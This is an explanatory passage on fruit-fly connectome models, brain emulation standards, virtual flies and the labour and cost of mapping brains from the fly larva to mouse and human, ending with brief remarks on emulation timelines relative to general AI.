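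The best evidence that a fly's wiring can help with such tasks comes from the adult. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) used a map of a male fly's central nervous system and trained one weight for every connection. On addition problems not seen in training, the network averaged 92.8%, compared with 67.9% for rewired networks in which every neuron kept its number of partners. On a task of matching scenes to descriptions, built from a 100-word vocabulary, the scores were 61.6% and 44.2%. So something about the arrangement of connections helps, beyond their number. The benefit could come from the exact wiring or just from the broad division into cell classes, which this rewiring also destroys. Therianos's stricter control could distinguish between these explanations.

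### Simulation and emulation

None of these networks was meant to reproduce a larva. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, whatever produces them internally. An emulation has to produce the outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions.

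The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, also gives a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation. The model must include nearly all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate connectome, represent different cell types, use at least point neurons and run on the timescale of spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which most neurons signal. A point neuron has a voltage and fires spikes but has no shape. The report's longer scale includes plasticity and neuromodulation, but this minimum does not. The standard applies to models, so the larval map can be assessed on how much of the necessary information it supplies.

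| Requirement | What the larval map supplies |
|---|---|
| Accurate connectivity | Dependable strong connections, but a quarter of synaptic sites belong to no identified neuron |
| About all neurons | Nearly all differentiated neurons of the brain, but not of the whole nervous system |
| Different cell types | 93 types based on wiring, many with unknown function |
| At least point neurons | The shape of each neuron, but not its electrical properties |
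| Timescale of spikes | Nothing |
| Plasticity (not in the minimum) | The location of the main learning circuits, but not how their synapses change |
| Neuromodulation (not in the minimum) | Some of the neurons that release dopamine and octopamine, but not the effects of these chemicals |

The map comes closest to meeting the first two requirements. Zanichelli and colleagues set the threshold for a "whole brain" at 90% of neurons in the report and 95% on the website, and the map meets both thresholds if "brain" excludes the subesophageal zone and nerve cord. For electrical properties and timing, a modeller has to borrow values from other experiments or guess them. The networks built by Therianos and by Yu and colleagues do neither. Their units pass on activity levels instead of spikes, and such units rank below point neurons in the report. Neither model qualifies as a minimal emulation. A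 model that did could still be inaccurate, because the standard doesn't cover how well a model's predictions match the animal.

### What the map leaves out

Synapse counts are only a proxy for connection strength. A synapse's effect also depends on the receiving neuron's receptors, and electron microscopy reveals little about these or about the ion channels that determine how easily a neuron fires. The map also leaves out gap junctions, the direct electrical contacts between neurons. It doesn't show how far neuropeptides and other modulators spread, or which neurons respond to them. For example, a hungry larva and a fed one could have the same wiring but behave differently.

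Recordings of neural activity could help fill these gaps, because a modeller can adjust the unknown values until the model behaves like the recorded brain. But no such recordings exist for the larva that was imaged, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets that combine wiring and activity from one animal as exceptionally rare. Even with recordings, several sets of values may fit equally well. The report therefore recommends experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and measure how the others respond.

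Later work has partly filled one gap, the identity of each neuron's transmitter. Wang and colleagues reported that they had identified it for 352 larval neurons and used machine learning to predict the rest. They predicted that 1,917 neurons release acetylcholine, 857 release glutamate and 160 release GABA. Acetylcholine usually excites, and the team treated glutamate and GABA as inhibitory. Accuracy was 98% for acetylcholine neurons but only 78% for glutamate and 59% for GABA. If a model uses only whether each neuron excites or inhibits, confusing glutamate with GABA does no harm, but mistaking either for acetylcholine turns inhibition into excitation.

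### How far wiring goes in the adult fly

The adult fly offers a better test of what wiring can predict, because researchers have built a spiking model of nearly its whole brain and checked the results in living flies. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons with a method called leaky integrate-and-fire. In its standard form, the voltage *V<sub>i</sub>* of neuron *i* follows

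τ d*V<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = *V*<sub>rest</sub> − *V<sub>i</sub>* + *I<sub>i</sub>*

Without input, the voltage leaks back to its resting level *V*<sub>rest</sub> at a speed set by τ. Synaptic input *I<sub>i</sub>* pushes it up or down, and if it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. When neuron *j* fires, its effect on neuron *i* is proportional to

*W*<sub>syn</sub> × *s<sub>j</sub>* × *n<sub>ij</sub>*

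where *n<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, and *s<sub>j</sub>* is +1 or −1 depending on the predicted transmitter. The constant *W*<sub>syn</sub>, the effect of one synapse, is the model's only free parameter. According to the neuroscience blogger Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the team fitted it by trial and error. Every neuron has the same threshold and time constant, and none fires without input.

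Shiu and colleagues first activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. In the model, sugar neurons firing 100 times a second activated MN9 in every run. When the researchers shuffled the connection weights, MN9 became active in only one of 100 networks. The shuffle preserved the overall distribution of weights but not each neuron's total input or output, so it was a looser control than Therianos's rewiring.

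The most informative test used 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region. The model predicted that 11 of them would activate MN9 if they fired 50 times a second. The team then used light to activate each type in living flies. Ten of those 11 types made the proboscis extend, as did four of the 95 that the model predicted would not activate MN9. The predictions were therefore 95% correct, but predicting no effect for every type would have been 87% correct, because only 14 types had an effect. A more useful measure is that the model identified 10 of those 14 types with only one false positive.

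The model was less good at predicting which neurons are necessary for the response to sugar. Earlier experiments had found five such types of neuron, but silencing each type in the model cut MN9's firing by more than 20% for only three of them. The team also tested the model on antennal grooming, which uses a largely separate circuit. Activating touch-sensitive neurons in the model identified a small set of neurons in the known grooming circuit.

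Some of the model's failures have likely explanations. A cell type called Phantom triggers proboscis extension in real flies but not in the model. Phantom probably works by inhibiting a second neuron that inhibits the feeding circuit. This has no effect in the model, where neurons have no baseline activity and the second neuron is already silent. The same simplification would cause errors in a model of the larva, whose neurons do have baseline activity. The model also missed Usnea, a cell type with a strong effect on feeding. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing the cell, so Usnea probably acts through neuropeptides, which the connectome doesn't show.

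This model comes close to the minimum standard for emulation. It has point neurons, spikes and a detailed connectome. It covers about 91% of the adult brain's roughly 140,000 neurons, which is enough to meet the report's threshold but not the website's. Its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit, so it barely represents cell types.

### Virtual flies

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Futurism reported that Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, called it "a copy of a biological brain". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes more modest claims.

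Eon Systems connected Shiu's brain model to an existing physics model of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two types of output neuron steer the fly, another sets its forward speed, and MN9 triggers feeding. The connectome helps determine when the fly turns or grooms, while controllers trained to imitate real flies control the leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. The simulated fly also has a visual system, but Eon describes its activity as "somewhat decorative" because it has little influence on behaviour.

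Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington posted a deliberately absurd counterpart, which The Transmitter covered. They attached a simulated connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* to a virtual fly's body and trained the model to control the body. A roundworm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain a program for six-legged walking, and the trained part of the model must have supplied it. Realistic movement is therefore poor evidence that a simulated brain works like the real one.

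Hobbyists went further in September, after the release of the male fly connectome that Cho and colleagues also used. Gizmodo (2026) described one project in which frames from the game Doom stimulate sensory neurons, neural activity operates the controls, and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine neurons. In a video of another project, Mario jumps around and repeatedly bumps into walls.

Mineault examined the demonstrations with available source code and concluded that most did not complete the loop from sensation to movement. In one, a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber. Its developer acknowledged that the fly could play only the one track it had learned. The fly also made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's own weights, and Mineault considered the connectome "beside the point" in them. Their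 developers could check this by rewiring the connectome, retraining the system and seeing whether it performs any worse.

### The case for partial models

A model can be useful to biologists without being an emulation. Shiu's model narrowed the search for neurons that trigger feeding, and even its failure on Usnea led the team to a useful experiment. It also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, named Ir94e after a receptor they carry, would discourage feeding but not enough to override a strong sugar signal. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions.

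This approach may suit insects particularly well. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and determines much of what a circuit does, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. In the adult fly's internal compass, for example, the neurons form a physical ring, and activity moves around it as the fly turns.

A similar model of the larva is now more feasible, since predicted transmitters indicate whether most connections are excitatory or inhibitory. The model would need to include baseline activity. To follow a signal from taste to feeding, it would also need the motor neurons in the subesophageal zone, which are in the image stack but not in the brain map. Testing the model would be harder for most of the larva's descending neurons, which researchers still had no genetic tools to target individually in 2023.

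## Time, labour and cost, from the larva to larger brains

Modelling a larger brain in this way requires a larger map, and even the larval map took 12 years, according to press reports. Science News' *Scientists have mapped an insect brain in greater detail than ever before* reports that Marta Zlatic was counting from the original idea, which came at about the time the team took the images. The 12 years therefore run from the imaging to publication in March 2023, and include years of analysis as well as tracing and proofreading.

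### How much work the larva took

Imaging was a small part of the project. In *A Complete Brain Wiring Map*, Gerhard reports Zlatic's estimate that imaging took a year and would now take weeks. Gizmodo's *First Complete Map of a Fly Brain Has Uncanny Similarities* gives an average of one day to image each neuron, which would add up to more than eight years for 3,016 neurons. That figure probably refers to tracing, because the microscope photographed whole slices, each containing parts of many neurons. If so, tracing took about 12 person-years, assuming eight-hour days and 2,000 working hours per person-year.

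A calculation from tracing speed gives a similar result. Schlegel, Costa and Jefferis, in *Learning from connectomics on the fly*, found that people traced about 0.1 millimetres of neuron an hour in the adult fly. They estimated that the adult brain contains 100 metres of neuronal branches and has 40 times the volume of the larva's. Scaling by volume gives the larva 2.5 metres of branches, which would take 12.5 person-years to trace. They seem to have compared the adult brain with the larva's whole central nervous system, so the larval brain alone should take less time, but they thought planning and analysis would at least double the total.

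In Science Friday's *The First Fully Mapped Animal Brain* (2023), Joshua Vogelstein described a much larger effort, with about 50 people tracing "all day every day" for a few years, followed by a few years of proofreading. Three years of that tracing would be 150 person-years before proofreading. Vogelstein was speaking from memory in a radio interview, and he said his part was the analysis. Some of the people he had in mind were probably also tracing circuits in the nerve cord, or tracing only part of the time. Michael Winding told Live Science, in *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons*, that more than 80 people had helped, but a headcount doesn't show how long each of them worked.

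Winding and colleagues give neither hours nor a budget in their description of the reconstruction, and no total cost appears to be public. The hours should still be recoverable, because the tracing program CATMAID stores the time of every edit. *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster* used such records to add up working time, leaving out any pause of three minutes or more. *Whole-body connectome of a segmented annelid larva*, a study of a marine worm, reports just over 2,970 hours of tracing and 782 of review, or a little under two person-years.

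Without a total of the hours worked, it is hard to judge the labour involved from the project's 12 years, since separate groups had traced half of the neurons for earlier circuit studies. A single team of full-time tracers might have finished much sooner with the same number of hours. By 2017, Schlegel and colleagues counted more than 15 laboratories and 50 researchers working on the shared images. They credited the project's success partly to this collaboration, which brought in expertise from different fields and kept the tracing focused on biological questions.

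### A forecast for the adult fly

In 2017, with the larval map nearing completion, Schlegel and colleagues estimated how long it would take to trace an adult fly's brain by hand. At 0.1 millimetres an hour, tracing 100 metres would take a million hours, or 500 person-years, which was their lowest estimate. Their highest was 5,000 person-years in the manuscript's abstract but 2,000 in the main text, which also estimates the cost at $50–200 million.

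Later measurements suggest that the true figure was towards the lower end, though above 500. The neurons in a map of an adult female's brain, finished in 2024, had a total length of about 149 metres, half as much again as the estimate. Tracing them at the same speed would have taken about 750 person-years. A separate estimate comes from the 2018 imaging project, whose tracers spent an average of 11 hours on each of 114 neurons that carry smell signals. At that rate, tracing every neuron in the adult brain would take nearly 800 person-years. Both figures are too low for a complete map, because the 149 metres exclude many fine twigs and the tracers stopped work on each smell neuron once they could classify it.

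Software did most of the work of mapping the adult fruit fly's brain, but people still had to proofread the results. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) puts the manual proofreading at about 33 person-years for 139,255 neurons, or about 28 minutes per neuron.

Schlegel and colleagues had calculated how accurate software would need to be if it made the tracing decisions and people corrected its mistakes. If a correction takes as long as a manual decision, the remaining labour is the original labour multiplied by the error rate. Cutting the labour a hundredfold therefore requires more than 99% accuracy, and more still if people also have to check the correct decisions. They thought the project would be plausible if the labour fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The fall from about 750 person-years to 33 is a factor of about 23.

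They were less accurate about the timing and the method. They expected a complete adult map within five years, but it took seven. They also thought automatic segmentation would need images as sharp in depth as they are across each slice, which only a slower kind of microscope could provide. But it worked on the existing 2018 images, whose slices are 40 nanometres thick.

Sebastian Seung, one of the project's leaders, said in UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* that reconstructing the whole diagram by hand would not have been possible. It was impossible in practice because it would have taken too much money and too many people. At the $100,000 a person-year implied by the 2017 forecast, 750 person-years would have cost $75 million.

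### What the 33 person-years leave out

The map of the adult fly brain began with images that Davi Bock's group at Janelia took over about 16 months. Dorkenwald and colleagues realigned the images, segmented the neurons automatically and built an online system where many people could correct the segmentation at once. Fly laboratories around the world first proofread the neurons they were studying. Teams at Princeton and Cambridge then proofread most of the remaining neurons, with help from volunteers. Separate software located about 130 million synapses.

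The 33 person-years cover only the proofreading, not the imaging, the computing or the years that several groups spent developing the software. The total is also hard to convert into money, because the consortium included volunteers, academics and employees of a company in the Philippines, and their time did not all cost the same.

The proofreaders also left more undone than the larval tracers did. In the adult map, 94% of the sending sites belong to a proofread neuron but only 45% of the receiving sites do, because most receiving sites are on small twigs that nobody has reattached. In the larva, 75% of all annotated sites are linked to a neuron. When Dorkenwald and colleagues had 826 neurons proofread again, the original versions scored 99.2% for accuracy by volume, a measure that missing thin twigs affect little. Reattaching the remaining twigs would add to the 28 minutes, perhaps by a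 lot.

The map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, published in *Cell* in September 2026, took a similar amount of work per neuron. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) estimate in the preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, that proofreading the 166,691 neurons took 44 person-years, or 32 minutes each. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* describes the 44 years as the labour for the whole reconstruction, but the preprint's figure covers only correcting the automatic segmentation. Producing the images took seven microscopes 13 months.

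These images had a resolution of eight nanometres in all three directions, the kind of data Schlegel and colleagues had hoped for. Yet the time per neuron was no lower than in the female brain, and the share of receiving sites attached to a neuron was about the same, at 42%. The two maps aren't directly comparable, because the male map includes long neurons that run through the neck and the two teams had different rules for what to proofread. Still, the results give no sign that sharper images alone reduce the labour.

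Small brains have become comparatively easy to map. At around half an hour per neuron, proofreading 3,016 neurons would take about 1,500 hours, less than one person-year. Vogelstein and Benjamin Pedigo told Gizmodo in 2023 that correcting future maps would take months instead of years, which now looks realistic for a brain the size of the larva's.

Januszewski and Jain (2026) acknowledge in *A connectomics milestone* that checking and annotating an adult fly's neurons still takes years of human effort. They work on segmentation at Google, which supplied the software for the male map. They report that adding synthetic neurons to the training data improved the speed and accuracy of their newest system, PATHFINDER. They do not say how many hours of proofreading this saves, so a cost estimate still has to use the 28 or 32 minutes.

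### The cost of a neuron

Researchers often compare projects by cost per neuron. The first map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose connections people drew by hand, cost about $16,500 a neuron, or $5 million for 302 neurons. Recent work on larval zebrafish has cost about $100 a neuron, and one projection puts the cost at $1 by 2030. The table applies these prices to other brains, but the totals are illustrations, not actual budgets.

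| Brain | Neurons | At $16,500 each | At $100 each | At $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly larva | 3,016 | $50 million | $300,000 | $3,000 |
| Zebrafish larva | 130,000 | $2.1 billion | $13 million | $130,000 |
| Adult fly | 139,255 | $2.3 billion | $14 million | $140,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $1.2 trillion | $7 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | $1.4 quadrillion | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

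The larval map probably cost between $600,000 and $7.5 million, or $200 to $2,500 a neuron. The lower figure is for 12 person-years of tracing and the higher is for 150, both at Schlegel and colleagues' assumed rate of $50,000 a person-year before overheads.

A cost per neuron is meaningful only if one knows what it includes. Proofreading the adult female fly's brain cost about $12 a neuron at the same rate of pay, far below the $100 for zebrafish. But the $12 excludes imaging and software, and the software may make errors at different rates in flies and fish. Neurons also vary in size. In the fly's brain, those in the central part are on average three times as long as those in the optic lobes, which process vision.

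### From the fly to the mouse

Cost estimates for a mouse connectome vary widely. In 2023 Wellcome, a British research charity, put imaging at $200–300 million and proofreading at $7–21 billion. That year Vogelstein told Science Friday that people were planning a mouse project that would take about a decade and cost about $1 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues also use $1 billion as a threshold for the mouse.

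Much of the disagreement is about how proofreading time grows with the size of a neuron. If a mouse neuron took 28 minutes, like a fly neuron, proofreading all 70 million would take about 17,000 person-years and cost around $800 million at $50,000 per person-year. But mouse neurons are much longer. Schlegel and colleagues put the length of neuronal branches in mouse cortex at 4.6 kilometres per cubic millimetre. If the rest of the brain is similar, the whole brain, at about 500 cubic millimetres, contains about 2,300 kilometres of branches. That is 33 millimetres per neuron, compared with about one millimetre in the fly. If errors are as frequent per metre as in the fly, proofreading would take about 500,000 person-years and cost $25 billion.

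Wellcome's range falls between these two results, closer to the second. The $1 billion figure requires a result close to the first. After Wellcome's imaging costs, $700–800 million would remain, or $10–11 a neuron, enough to pay for about 25 minutes of work. The software would have to make around 30 times fewer errors per metre in a mouse than it did in the fly, or correct most of them itself. Some improvement is likely even with the same software, because fly neurons have unusually fine branches. The size of this improvement is uncertain, but a pilot project on part of a mouse brain could measure it.

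Imaging also becomes a serious constraint again in larger brains, although Zlatic told Gerhard that it no longer limits progress "with these small brains". For the male fly, the seven microscopes needed about 7.6 microscope-years to image 0.082 cubic millimetres, or 92 microscope-years per cubic millimetre. In 2017, Schlegel and colleagues had calculated 400 years for a single microscope of this kind. At the male fly's rate, a whole mouse brain would still take 46,000 microscope-years. Schlegel and colleagues also mentioned microscopes with many parallel beams, which could in theory image a cubic millimetre in six months. A mouse brain would then take 250 microscope-years, or five years with 50 machines. But these microscopes need the tissue to be cut differently, which would probably produce thicker slices and could make automatic segmentation harder.

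The projected price of $1 a neuron looks doubtful for a mouse if it is meant to include imaging, because Wellcome's estimate for imaging alone comes to $3–4 a neuron.

### The human brain

Imaging a human brain would cost $500–700 billion if Wellcome's costs for a mouse brain were scaled up by volume, since a human brain is about 2,400 times larger. That is several times the $86 billion that the cheapest column of the table gives for the whole map, so even that column is misleading. Proofreading at the fly's rate of 28 minutes a neuron would take 20 million person-years, before allowing for the greater length of human neurons. Januszewski and Jain describe mapping all 86 billion neurons as not yet possible.

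These estimates are based on people correcting errors at about the present rate. If software could find and fix nearly all of its own mistakes, proofreading would become mainly a computing cost, and the mouse and human estimates would fall sharply. Imaging would not become cheaper in the same way, because someone would still have to cut and scan the tissue.

The price of genome sequencing has fallen this far. Schlegel and colleagues note that the first human genome took 13 years and $3 billion, while by 2017 sequencing one took hours and cost less than $1,000. They ask whether connectomics could see a similar fall, which is still unknown. A second human genome has the same amount of DNA as the first, but connectomics has to become cheaper while moving to brains thousands of times larger.

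### When emulation might come

Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers may be able to emulate small brains within a decade, for low hundreds of millions of dollars. The wiring map would be a minor part of that budget. At $100 a neuron, mapping a zebrafish larva's brain would cost $13 million. Most of the money would presumably go on measuring what the map leaves out, such as the properties of individual neurons and their activity.

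The roundworm shows why a wiring map, however cheap, isn't enough to explain how a nervous system works. Its wiring diagram has been available since 1986, but Schlegel and colleagues point out that for a long time researchers could use it to explain only a few basic circuits, because they did not know which transmitters the neurons used, how active the neurons were or how they affected behaviour.

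Zebrafish larvae may be the best test of the optimistic view. They are transparent, so researchers can record activity across the brain of a living larva and then map the same brain. Januszewski and Jain report that their team has released a preliminary dataset of this kind, called Fish Fire&Wire, for a single larva. A fully proofread zebrafish map was still in preparation in September 2026. Once the activity recordings and a proofread map are both available, modellers can fit a model to part of a fish's recorded activity and check whether it predicts the rest. If good models need many more measurements than these, they will cost more and take longer to build than the optimistic view predicts, however cheap the maps become.

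A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, written with AI assistance, argues that emulation of a human brain will come after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. This is compatible with the forecast for small brains. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, it is not transparent, and researchers cannot do the experiments on it that they do on fish and flies. The costs above make the memo's conclusion plausible if general AI arrives in the next decade or so, but they do not show when it will arrive.

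Whether human brain emulation or general AI comes first matters for AI strategy. Some people hope that emulated humans could offer a safer route to advanced AI, or help supervise it, because they would think and value things as people do. If general AI comes first, emulations cannot serve either purpose for the first such systems, and researchers will have to work on making those systems safe without them.

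General AI could bring brain emulation closer. Segmentation and proofreading would probably benefit first, because they are done entirely on computers and people's past corrections can serve as training data. Recording from living brains and testing a model's predictions would still take laboratory time, and nobody yet has a way to record every neuron in a human brain.
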